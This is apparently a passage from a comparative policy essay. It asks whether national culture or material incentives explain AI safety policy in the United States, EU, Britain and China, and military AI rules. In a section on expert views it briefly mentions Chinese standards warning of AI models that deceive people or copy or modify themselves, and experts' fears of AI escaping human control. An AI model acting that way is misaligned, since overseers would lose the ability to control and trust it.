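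The Omnibus also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. The ban followed a scandal at the start of the year over such images made by Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. It matches European concern for personal dignity, but it is weak evidence of a distinctive European culture, because Congress had already made it a crime to publish such images in May 2025 and few European businesses had anything to lose from the ban.

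The Omnibus therefore loosened one set of rules and tightened another in a single law. A theory that Europeans are cautious does not predict both changes, and neither does a theory that they have become less cautious.

### Britain and the summits

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023 at Bletchley Park and founded its AI Safety Institute at the same time. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 it declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and three days later it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The promised bill was still on hold in April 2026. In November a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

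Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration, but they gave different reasons. The British government objected that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, while the United States objected to excessive regulation. Britain also had an economic reason to stay close to Washington, because it was seeking investment from American technology companies.

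Signatures at the summits moved more quickly than any national culture could:

| Summit | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley, November 2023** | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| **Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement)** | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| **Paris, February 2025** | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Signed | Signed | Signed |

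The United States refused to sign the summit declaration in Paris but signed the one in New Delhi a year later, under the same president. Its position changed less than the two decisions suggest. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary and largely about access to AI and its economic benefits, and the American delegation rejected global governance of AI during the summit. A government can sign one text and refuse another without changing its views, so counting signatures is a poor way to measure AI risk policy unless researchers also compare the contents of the texts.

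Name changes are not much better evidence. CSIS notes that the United States, like Britain, renamed its safety institute, which is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that the hosts in Paris and New Delhi removed "safety" from the titles of their summits. Four countries with different histories dropped the same word within about a year. They may have been following one another, or trying to attract the same investors. Britain's institute still studies loss of control under its new name.

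Under three prime ministers, Britain has relied on an expert body and has never passed a general AI law. This is the most promising British evidence for culture, because it resembles the trust in experts that Jasanoff found in British biotechnology policy. Incentives can also explain it. An institute costs companies little and gives Britain influence that its small share of the industry would not. Burnham's call fits the same pattern, since he asked other governments for an agreement without reviving the British bill. Events better explain the timing of his call, which followed months of AI security incidents and a change of prime minister.

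### Subcultures and persistent arguments

A culturalist can accept all of these reversals and still argue that they are contests between subcultures. One such contest took place in Washington. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the 30-day review as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

But Bloomfield's subcultures disagree about who the enemy is, whereas both American factions regarded China as the rival. The factions disagreed about whether a dangerous model or a delayed release would harm the United States more, as one would expect of officials who defend computer networks and officials who promote an industry. To show that beliefs divided them, a researcher would need evidence that the officials on each side had taken much the same position before they held those jobs.

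The timing gives the theory mixed support. If subcultures compete for power, policy should usually change after new people take over. That happened with the American repeal in January 2025 and Burnham's call in November 2026. The Digital Omnibus and Britain's turn in early 2025 are less clear, because they came some time after elections. The American turn of spring 2026 and the joint paper of November 2023 came without a change of leadership. Sacks had left as AI czar by June 2026, which might have weakened the opponents of regulation, but in May he and his allies were still strong enough to stop the signing.

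The other reply is that a country's arguments can stay the same while its policy changes. Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and repeated the charge thirteen months later. In between, the White House had gone from opposing state safety laws to reviewing models itself. Lennett notes that the order Trump signed in June and the draft he had rejected opened with the same passage, about a country that refuses to stifle innovation. Even Amodei, after signing the accord, told reporters, "As the president has said, whoever wins AI wins."

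This persistence supports the second generation's view that leaders draw on a shared stock of justifications. Trump appealed to the race with China when he rejected the review in May, and Lutnick spoke of strengthening American leadership when he announced that officials had approved Fable. But if the same argument can justify both less control and more, it does not explain which one a government chose.

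Arguments that persist in a country could still limit which policies it chooses. Every federal measure of 2026 was voluntary or rested on national security, and the executive did not defend any of them as a way to slow down. If these arguments constrain policy, Congress will probably reject or rewrite the SAFE AI Act clause that would let officials limit the growth of capabilities, because the clause is hard to present as a way of winning. If the clause passes after another serious incident, that would show the constraint was weak.

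### What converged and what did not

By the end of 2026 the three governments were closer in some respects than they had been in early 2025, when Washington had just dropped its reporting duty:

| | End of 2023 | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (federal)** | New order to report safety tests | No duty | Voluntary review and accord, one temporary ban |
| **European Union** | Political agreement on the AI Act | Act in force, but not its duties for models | Duties for models in effect, high-risk duties delayed |
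| **Britain** | Expert institute, no statute | Renamed institute, no statute | Expert institute, no statute, call for a global pact |

The American executive branch and Britain now both test models before release under agreements with developers. The EU's rules have stayed binding despite pressure from European companies and Washington. The difference in legal form therefore survived a shift in incentives. This may be explained just by how hard EU law is to repeal, since the European Parliament and most member governments would have had to agree.

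CSIS finds a good deal of agreement on what developers should do. American state bills, the EU's rules and companies' voluntary commitments all include a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. Some of the influence ran from America to Europe. Biden's order supplied the idea of a threshold based on computing power, which European negotiators used as a benchmark and state legislators kept after Trump revoked the order. CSIS attributes the agreement to the same small group of companies, researchers and campaigners advising legislators on both sides of the Atlantic. Shared policy ideas explain the agreement better than national culture does, although companies would also push for similar rules so that they had only one set to obey.

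EU and American state laws still differ on which models and harms they cover. The EU's heavier duties start at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, while California's law starts at 10²⁶ and applies in full only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counts about eighteen models above the European threshold and three above the Californian one. American state laws define catastrophe as dozens of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

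Europe's broader list of harms is what one would expect from a political culture that values rights. Material incentives could also explain it, because the list burdens Europe little as long as most of the covered models are foreign. If European governments keep the threshold and the list when Mistral complains that the rules hold it back, that would support the cultural explanation. But in 2023, when Mistral was only seven months old, the French government took its side.

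## China: a case that both explanations fit

China has had the same leader since 2012, yet its AI policy has changed direction several times. Neither elections nor a fixed national culture can explain these changes.

Four features of Chinese policy need explaining. China regulated early, with binding rules for recommendation algorithms in March 2022 and for deepfakes in January 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. The government promotes the use of AI throughout the economy through its AI+ campaign. Leading Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models (the numbers a trained model runs on), so anyone can use them. Since 2023, officials have paid more attention to the dangers of frontier models.

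### How frontier risk reached the leadership

In the late 2010s, some Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risks from AI. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how this concern entered policy, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of media reports and party documents. In 2021, when regulators cared mainly about political content, a science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua University called for AI to remain under human control.

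Contact with foreign experts strengthened the scientists' position. In May 2023 leading Chinese academics signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. In November Chinese representatives went to Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Several well-connected Chinese experts decided that China needed one too. At the Third Plenum, a major meeting the following July, the Communist Party called for a system to supervise AI safety, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become the national institute.

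The winner was a coalition called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which made its debut alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name reverses the English order and puts development before safety. CnAISDA links existing institutions, with Tsinghua at the centre, and its supporters include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff or budget, whereas Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. It does not test models itself, though some of its members do.

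Singer and colleagues believe the experts are sincerely worried, but that the government backed them largely because it wanted a place in global discussions. Norms that spread between countries therefore explain better than Chinese tradition why China wanted such a body. Material incentives explain why it is so weak, since an association that does no testing places no burden on Chinese developers.

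Official concern has since grown. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI that warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) reports that Xi made safety one of the four main parts of a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 and repeated the call for those measures. The third edition of China's AI safety framework followed in September and added risks from AI agents, cyberattacks and systems that improve themselves, according to the Greek news site Enikos, citing the Guardian. These are mostly statements. Sheehan reports strict rules for companion chatbots but describes the safeguards for AI agents as still emerging.

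### Talks with Washington

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, stalled. The Americans sent technical specialists to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation consisted more of foreign affairs officials with other priorities. The two countries held no further official talks on AI for two years.

Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two presidents then agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue would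 also cover how to test models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Six days after Bessent's speech, the United States published a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Xiao had advised both governments in September to avoid new technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19 and called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions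 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

Xi broke with decades of precedent by welcoming Trump at the airport. If memories of foreign humiliation drove Chinese policy, one might expect him to have cancelled the meeting. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes the welcome to material interest, because China badly needs to stop further export controls. But leaders who remember humiliation might also value a summit at which the American president treats them as equals. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the same week, so the visit is weak evidence for either explanation.

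### Arguments from Chinese history

The cultural explanation draws on ideas that long predate AI. In 1898 Liang Qichao fled to Japan after the Qing dynasty crushed a reform movement he supported. The Ideas Letter's *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists* describes his unfinished novel about China as a future superpower, which he wrote to convince readers of the importance of science and technology. Chinese science fiction has returned to the theme ever since.

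Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy, develops the argument in *China's Last Bus*, published in Asterisk. Chinese pupils learn that the Qing closed the country, missed the industrial revolution and then lost to European and Japanese armies. Officials sum up the lesson in a phrase that Mao adapted from Stalin, "those who fall behind get beaten." These history lessons matter to the argument because they are compulsory, so the belief can reach people outside the defence establishment, including regulators and company founders.

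Qian also points to the more recent layoffs at state enterprises, where over 24 million people had lost their jobs by the end of 1999 while other regions grew rich. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, a fear that anyone who misses the current opportunity will never get another. People later took up English lessons, then coding, then AI with the same urgency. In one survey, more than 85% of Chinese respondents but fewer than 45% of Americans said AI does more good than harm. Qian suggests that some Chinese respondents may have said so because they were afraid of being left behind.

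This attitude is better evidence than a slogan from an AI plan because it appears in several earlier episodes. But it explains why people adopt AI, not why the state regulates it. The attitude may not be cultural either, since workers with little protection against unemployment have good reason to learn whatever employers want.

Political culture might also affect how China handles accidents. Qian notes that most records of the layoffs were censored or left out of official accounts. A culturalist could argue that a party used to hiding its failures would learn too little from an accident with a Chinese model. The same habit could explain why China introduced controls on what chatbots say before systems for reporting accidents. But officials in many countries hide mistakes to protect their careers, as British officials did over mad cow disease. China's new plans for early warning and emergency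 response also suggest its leaders see the problem. A serious accident at a Chinese developer would be a good test, particularly if outsiders could compare what officials knew with what they published.

### Arguments from power and growth

The most detailed material explanation comes from Singer and Sheehan, who argue that China tightens control over AI when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels vulnerable. They divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

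| Period | China's view of its position in AI | State of the economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2017 to early 2020** | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| **2020 to late 2022** | Level or ahead in important areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | A crackdown on technology companies, and rules for algorithms and deepfakes |
| **Late 2022 to early 2025** | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI, and a delay to a general AI law |
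| **From early 2025** | Close to the frontier, after DeepSeek | Weak | Labelling rules and closer supervision of DeepSeek |

Singer and Sheehan say that technological confidence and economic growth moved together until 2025, but their figures fit confidence better than growth. China had few rules in the first period despite fast growth, and the crackdown began in 2020, when growth was only 2.3%. Since then the government has added rules for companion chatbots even though youth unemployment is still close to 17%.

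Confidence is hard to measure without using policy as evidence of it, but Singer and Sheehan offer some signs independent of policy for the second period, such as Chinese companies' dominance of the world market for facial recognition. The later periods begin with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, two events that Chinese regulators did not control.

The best evidence for the material explanation is China's rule on generative AI. The April 2023 draft required developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was practically impossible. Chinese scholars published objections, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the suggestions. The material explanation predicts this sequence of lobbying followed by concessions.

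Developers still had to prevent their chatbots from producing politically sensitive content. The government gave way on a demand that would have stopped companies from operating, but it kept the political controls. One would expect this if culture filters incentives, but also if the party's strongest interest is staying in power.

China's release of open-weight models is easier to explain by interests. A follower can win users by giving away what the leader sells, and provincial governments can adapt a free model far more cheaply than train their own. Fu Ying also defends openness on safety grounds, arguing that outsiders can find problems in an open model more easily. If openness is a follower's strategy, China should restrict its best models as it catches up. In October the Commerce Ministry proposed export controls covering the largest models, which fits this prediction and would be surprising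 if openness expressed a lasting belief in sharing technology.

### Chips and the race to general intelligence

Americans often describe the AI race as a sprint to AGI, while Chinese policy emphasises applications in factories, hospitals and offices. In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) attributes this emphasis partly to a lack of computing power. Chan says Chinese companies are also trying to build AI that improves itself, but they have few chips and are progressing more slowly, so they think a rapid takeoff is far away. Policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on supply chains and adoption.

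Some people dispute the claim that China is uninterested in AGI. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several experts long insisted it was true, then interviews a dozen specialists about it. Xiao notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Z.ai, two leading Chinese developers, have recently discussed AGI in public. The government may want applications while some Chinese companies want AGI, so researchers should say whose goals they mean.

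Explanations of the official emphasis on applications differ in what they predict if access to chips changes:

| Explanation | If chips become easier to get | If chips become harder to get |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortage of computing power** | Officials move towards large training runs and AGI | Officials stress applications even more |
| **Need for economic growth** | Applications stay first while the economy is weak | Applications stay first |
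| **Belief that industry renews the nation** | Applications stay first | Applications stay first |
| **Fear of falling behind, left by the "century of humiliation"** | China races for AGI if its rival does | The state reserves scarce chips for a project to catch up |

The last two explanations are cultural, but they predict opposite policies. Someone who remembers the industrial revolution as a failure to build factories will want to spread AI through industry, while someone who remembers it as a failure to invent will want to reach AGI first. A culturalist therefore has to choose a reading of the history before looking at the policy.

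The American rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 makes chips harder for Chinese companies to get. Since October 2023 the United States had banned sending advanced chips to third countries for companies based in China. Those companies could still rent time on such chips in foreign data centers, apparently legally, and chip imports rose sharply in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

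The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports, and data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule can also cover chips installed before it, if a data center later uses them to give Chinese companies computing power above the limit (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)).

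The rule is useful to researchers because it could change China's access to chips within months, much faster than culture changes. But three of the four explanations predict that China will go on stressing applications when chips are scarce, so if it does, only the fourth, fear of falling behind, will look less likely. Easier access would be more informative, because a government held back only by a chip shortage should then turn towards AGI. Even then, researchers could not tell whether the need for growth or a belief in industry better explains China's policy unless the economy also recovered.

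The 2026 rule may be a better test of China's domestic regulation. If Singer and Sheehan are right, a government that suddenly feels vulnerable should ease its demands on developers, as China's did in 2023. But American chip controls, ChatGPT, slow growth and street protests against Covid lockdowns had all come within a few months then, so nobody can say which mattered most. The 2026 rule arrived with fewer other shocks. If regulators approve models faster in 2027 and drop expensive technical tests, that would support the incentives explanation. If they change nothing while Chinese developers fall further behind, culture would look more likely. If they relax technical tests but keep the questions about politics, the result would again fit either a cultural filter or an interest in staying in power.

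Researchers would have to check that the US rule reduced the supply of computing power, since Washington may grant licences and companies may find ways around it. Beijing might also keep its own regulations in place because it expects to negotiate an end to the US rule.

### Is regime security an interest or a culture?

The Communist Party's wish to stay in power counts as a material incentive here because it concerns keeping office. Any ruler might have it, with or without a Confucian or revolutionary tradition. Censorship of chatbots is then a burden the party imposes on developers to protect itself.

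Some of China's behaviour looks like calculation. The number of generative AI services that registered with the internet regulator rose from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials may have come to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user while a viral post reaches millions. If so, officials changed their view of the threat after gaining experience, as a materialist would expect. But registrations may also have risen only because companies had built more chatbots.

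Culture may still determine what the party sees as a threat. Two governments can be equally intent on surviving yet disagree about whether a chatbot's remark on history endangers them. To test whether culture causes such a disagreement, a researcher could compare China with Vietnam, another one-party communist state. If both face similar risks of unrest but only Chinese officials treat historical questions as dangerous, and have done so since before the internet existed, the desire to survive would not fully explain Chinese policy. If both respond in the same way, their shared political system would be a simpler explanation than Chinese culture.

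Regime security is also too broad to predict much by itself. Rapid adoption of AI could protect the party by producing growth, or endanger it by destroying jobs. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* argues that if the plan succeeds too well, it might disrupt society faster than the state can manage. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that concern about unemployment has risen sharply over the past two years, and that the party now also worries about how anxious the public is. A government could therefore claim to be protecting the regime whether it slowed adoption or sped it up. Researchers can test the explanation only if they first find out whether the leaders considered slower growth or job losses the greater danger.

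### What experts in the two countries say

If culture strongly shaped ideas about AI risk, Chinese and American experts would probably worry about different things. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) compares public statements from the two countries. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for "artificial general intelligence", then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and searched American sources in a similar way. They prioritized officials, senior academics and others likely to advise governments.

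Experts in China and the United States had warned of AI systems that escape human control and of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Chinese standards from 2024 told companies to be careful with models that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. The standards also covered socialist values, a topic with no American counterpart in the study.

Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security, so their results show that such concerns exist in both countries, but not how common they are. If 5% of Chinese experts and 50% of American experts held a view, this method could still produce equally long lists of quotations for both countries. Wasil and Durgin say their study was not systematic, and it left out private discussions. One of the warnings in its American section came from Yoshua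 Bengio, a scientist based in Canada who had testified to the US Senate.

Chan warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fears about AI, since Chinese leaders and company founders seldom describe it as a threat to human existence. Johnston warns against the opposite mistake of exaggerating how much the two countries differ. Readers can make the first mistake by relying on a list of similar quotations and the second by relying on a few hostile editorials.

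China's response to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown illustrates Johnston's point. Amodei had tied the proposal to tighter chip controls on China. The Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", and some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that official criticism was mostly about how Amodei had described China. Many people in Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical rather than opposed. They doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan unworkable, and some influential members of the policy community said in conversation that they were interested in slowing development.

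Many Americans had the same doubts. Chinese state media accused American companies of using safety to keep out competitors, which is close to what Sacks meant by "regulatory capture". Chinese experts argued that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep finding reasons to think China is about to overtake them, although evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind.

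The similarity counts against the idea that Chinese culture makes experts there uniquely indifferent to AI risk. It is weaker evidence that incentives drive both countries' policies, because experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences could come to share beliefs. A stronger study would choose experts from the same professions without knowing their opinions, ask them identical questions in private, and repeat the questions after a change in access to chips. If Chinese experts' expectations about AGI changed with the supply of computing power, that would be good evidence for Chan's explanation.

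## Military AI: similar choices by dissimilar states

Strategic culture should be more likely to explain policy on military AI than on other uses of AI, because scholars developed the concept to explain how states think about force. If it matters here, armed forces with different traditions should make different choices even when they face similar threats, as Farrell and Payne expect. A realist would instead expect the states that can build the most advanced weapons to protect their freedom to use them, whatever their history.

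### Rules for autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Since 2014, governments have discussed rules for such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On November 21, 2026, the parties decided to spend two years developing an international agreement.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had wanted to go further and sponsored a proposal to start negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference chose "develop" instead, Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts who draft the text will also recommend whether it should be binding, according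 to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and both argue that existing humanitarian law is enough. The US had proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to draft (IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) describes how each country has defended its position. Russia calls regulation of autonomous weapons "premature" because it considers them a future technology, yet it praises the precision of autonomous features in existing weapons. American policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a 2018 US paper called a flexible term. Neither position would rule out a weapon that the country wants to build.

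China says it supports a ban, but its definition makes the ban very narrow. Bode and colleagues list five features a weapon must have to be banned under China's 2018 proposal. It must be lethal, operate without any human control, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. The ban would not cover a weapon with an off switch, so China could accept it and go on developing its loitering munitions, which circle an area in search of a target and can reportedly identify one themselves. Amnesty International even listed China with the United States, Russia and India among countries that prefer national guidelines or existing law, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*.

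Chinese officials have mainly worried that more advanced states would use autonomous weapons to "start a war or pursue hegemony". This fits the material-incentives prediction that a country behind in a technology will welcome limits on the countries ahead of it.

Votes in the UN General Assembly show governments' positions better than the Geneva talks do. In Geneva a single objection can stop a proposal, so a government that dislikes the proposal can stay silent and let Russia take the blame for blocking it. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

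Less than two years earlier, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed a General Assembly resolution on these weapons (Human Rights Watch, *UN*, 2025). The American vote changed more than American policy did, because the earlier resolution set up a meeting, while the later one called for negotiations. The United States had helped to block negotiations in 2021 (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2021) and still opposed them under President Biden in 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023). Still, American policy did change somewhat. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two countries had put an agreement in doubt. A senior diplomat told Le Poidevin that the American position had hardened over the previous six months.

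The United States, Russia and Israel have very different traditions, but all three invest heavily in autonomous weapons. The seven countries that proposed negotiations are just as varied, and include neutral Austria and Ireland, a NATO member, and three Latin American states. Most would lose little from a ban because they are not leading developers of such weapons.

France and Germany are harder for a materialist to explain. Both have large arms industries, and France has nuclear weapons, yet IBTimes UK lists them among at least 50 countries that want a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. A culturalist might point to a European attachment to law. A materialist could answer that the two countries expect a definition that excludes their own weapons, as China's would. If France and Germany have to decide during the drafting in Geneva whether to accept a definition that covers something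 they are building, their decision may show who is right.

### Who endorsed the summit declarations

Governments have also made voluntary commitments at three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. These are separate from the civilian summits that began at Bletchley Park. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compares the results:

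| Summit | United States | China | Countries endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Hague, 2023** | Endorsed | Endorsed | More than 50 |
| **Seoul, 2024** | Endorsed | Did not endorse | More than 60 |
| **A Coruña, Spain, February 2026** | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | 40 within three weeks |

Of the 85 countries that attended the meeting in Spain, 35 endorsed the declaration that day. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) describes its 20 non-binding principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45 endorsing countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, but not Russia, India or Israel.

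Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on the list although they want a binding treaty, so a country's absence does not show that it wants to avoid restrictions. An endorsement is also weak evidence of restraint. Ukraine endorsed the principles during a war in which it relies on drones, and it could do so without giving up any drones.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarises an argument by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, that the United States refused in order to protect its lead and that China refused because it is catching up and needs room to develop its own systems. Both reasons are material and plausible, though a Chinese newspaper is not a neutral judge of American motives. But they don't explain why both countries endorsed the 2023 document. The difference may be partly due to the documents' content, since an adviser to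 the summit told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed tension between the United States and Europe.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared falling behind their adversaries. The prisoner's dilemma describes a binding treaty better than this document, which a government could sign and then ignore.

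A 2025 vote on AI and nuclear weapons is stronger evidence for the incentives explanation. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining the two, which put Britain, France and Pakistan on the same side as the United States, Russia and China. The first three later endorsed the declaration in Spain, whose drafters had left out an expert commission's call for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. States with very different traditions thus acted alike where they shared a material interest, and divided again when the text did not affect that interest. They resisted an outside rule on their arsenals, but Trump and Xi readily accepted human control as a principle when they agreed on it themselves in September 2026.

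### Imitation under rivalry

Similar policies could also come from copying. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* studies 140 Chinese articles published between 1988 and 2022, mostly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The sample includes every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, whose title contains the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military". Ninety of the articles (64%) mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined.

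Chinese interest followed American events from the start. The first article, in 1988, called for "some sense of urgency" about software for military decisions because the United States was developing it quickly. Few others appeared until 2015. Interest then grew rapidly after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy, a plan to regain a military advantage through technologies such as AI and autonomy, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a leading player of the board game Go in 2016. The White House published two reports on AI that year, and China's national AI plan followed in July 2017. Some analysts thought the plan closely resembled the American reports.

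This pattern fits the realist expectation that states copy their strongest rival. But no war had yet tested the Third Offset Strategy, so Chinese strategists were responding to America's reputation as well as to proven results. One defence engineer wrote that being backward means "being under the control of others", which is close to the lesson Chinese pupils learn about the Qing dynasty. Rivalry may explain why Chinese strategists watched the United States, while historical memory may explain why its progress alarmed them so much.

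The method over-represents enthusiasts, because an officer who thinks AI matters little will seldom write an article about its military uses. Two authors, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, did however warn that AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Frequent mentions of the United States also do not prove that China is imitating it, since the United States publishes a great deal about its armed forces. Researchers could check whether Chinese articles on an older technology, such as submarines, cite the United States as often. If they do, the figures reflect a general habit of watching the strongest military power and are weak evidence about AI.

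### Chinese and Russian ideas about future war

In *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compared Chinese and Russian military writing from January 2014 to October 2024. They coded the texts' statements about AI, grouped the results into themes, and identified seven "core assumptions" in the Russian debate and six in the Chinese one.

Writers in both countries expect AI to speed up command, spread autonomous weapons and give a decisive advantage to whoever masters it first. Both treat American command networks as the standard, and both fear falling behind the United States. Their differences are mostly about how AI will change an armed force:

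| | Russian writers | Chinese writers |
|---|---|---|
| **AI in command** | Supports human commanders | Joins with them in a "hybrid intelligence" |
| **Military organisation** | Rarely discuss it | Expect changing groups of people and small machines to replace many traditional units |
| **Main concern** | Threats to deterrence and sovereignty | A chance to leap ahead of the United States |
| **Place in military theory** | Extends existing ideas about information warfare | Creates a new form of warfare |

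A common rival and a common technology probably explain the similarities between Chinese and Russian military AI better than shared Marxist roots do. Those roots could contribute, because both countries' traditions of military thought hold that material and technological progress changes the character of war. But American strategists without those roots have pursued much the same systems.

The differences could have material or cultural causes. Puranen and Kukkola suggest that China's optimism may reflect its material position as a rising power, and that Cold War ideas, a cultural factor, may still influence Russian thinking. Adamsky credited Soviet officers with recognising a revolution in warfare before the Americans did, but in Puranen and Kukkola's comparison the Russians are the more traditional thinkers, which is hard to explain if national styles last.

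Military writing is also an unreliable guide to what armed forces do. Puranen and Kukkola note that the Russian armed forces kept preparing for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence while theorists wrote about more futuristic conflicts. Bode and colleagues report that observers of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine described Russia's use of AI and autonomous features as minimal.

### Acquiring a weapon and using it

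The strongest similarities so far concern which weapons states want and which rules they resist. Culture might still determine how they use those weapons. *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*, a study in a Russian journal, gives an example from the Second World War. Britain, Japan and the United States all had aircraft carriers, but the British navy used them mainly to support its battleships, while the American and Japanese navies built task forces around them.

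The example clearly separates acquiring a weapon from using it, but it does not support an explanation based on national culture. Britain and the United States were culturally much closer to each other than either was to Japan, yet the American and Japanese navies made the same choice. Both expected to fight across the Pacific, where carriers were especially useful. Incentives can therefore explain how armed forces use a weapon as well as why they buy it.

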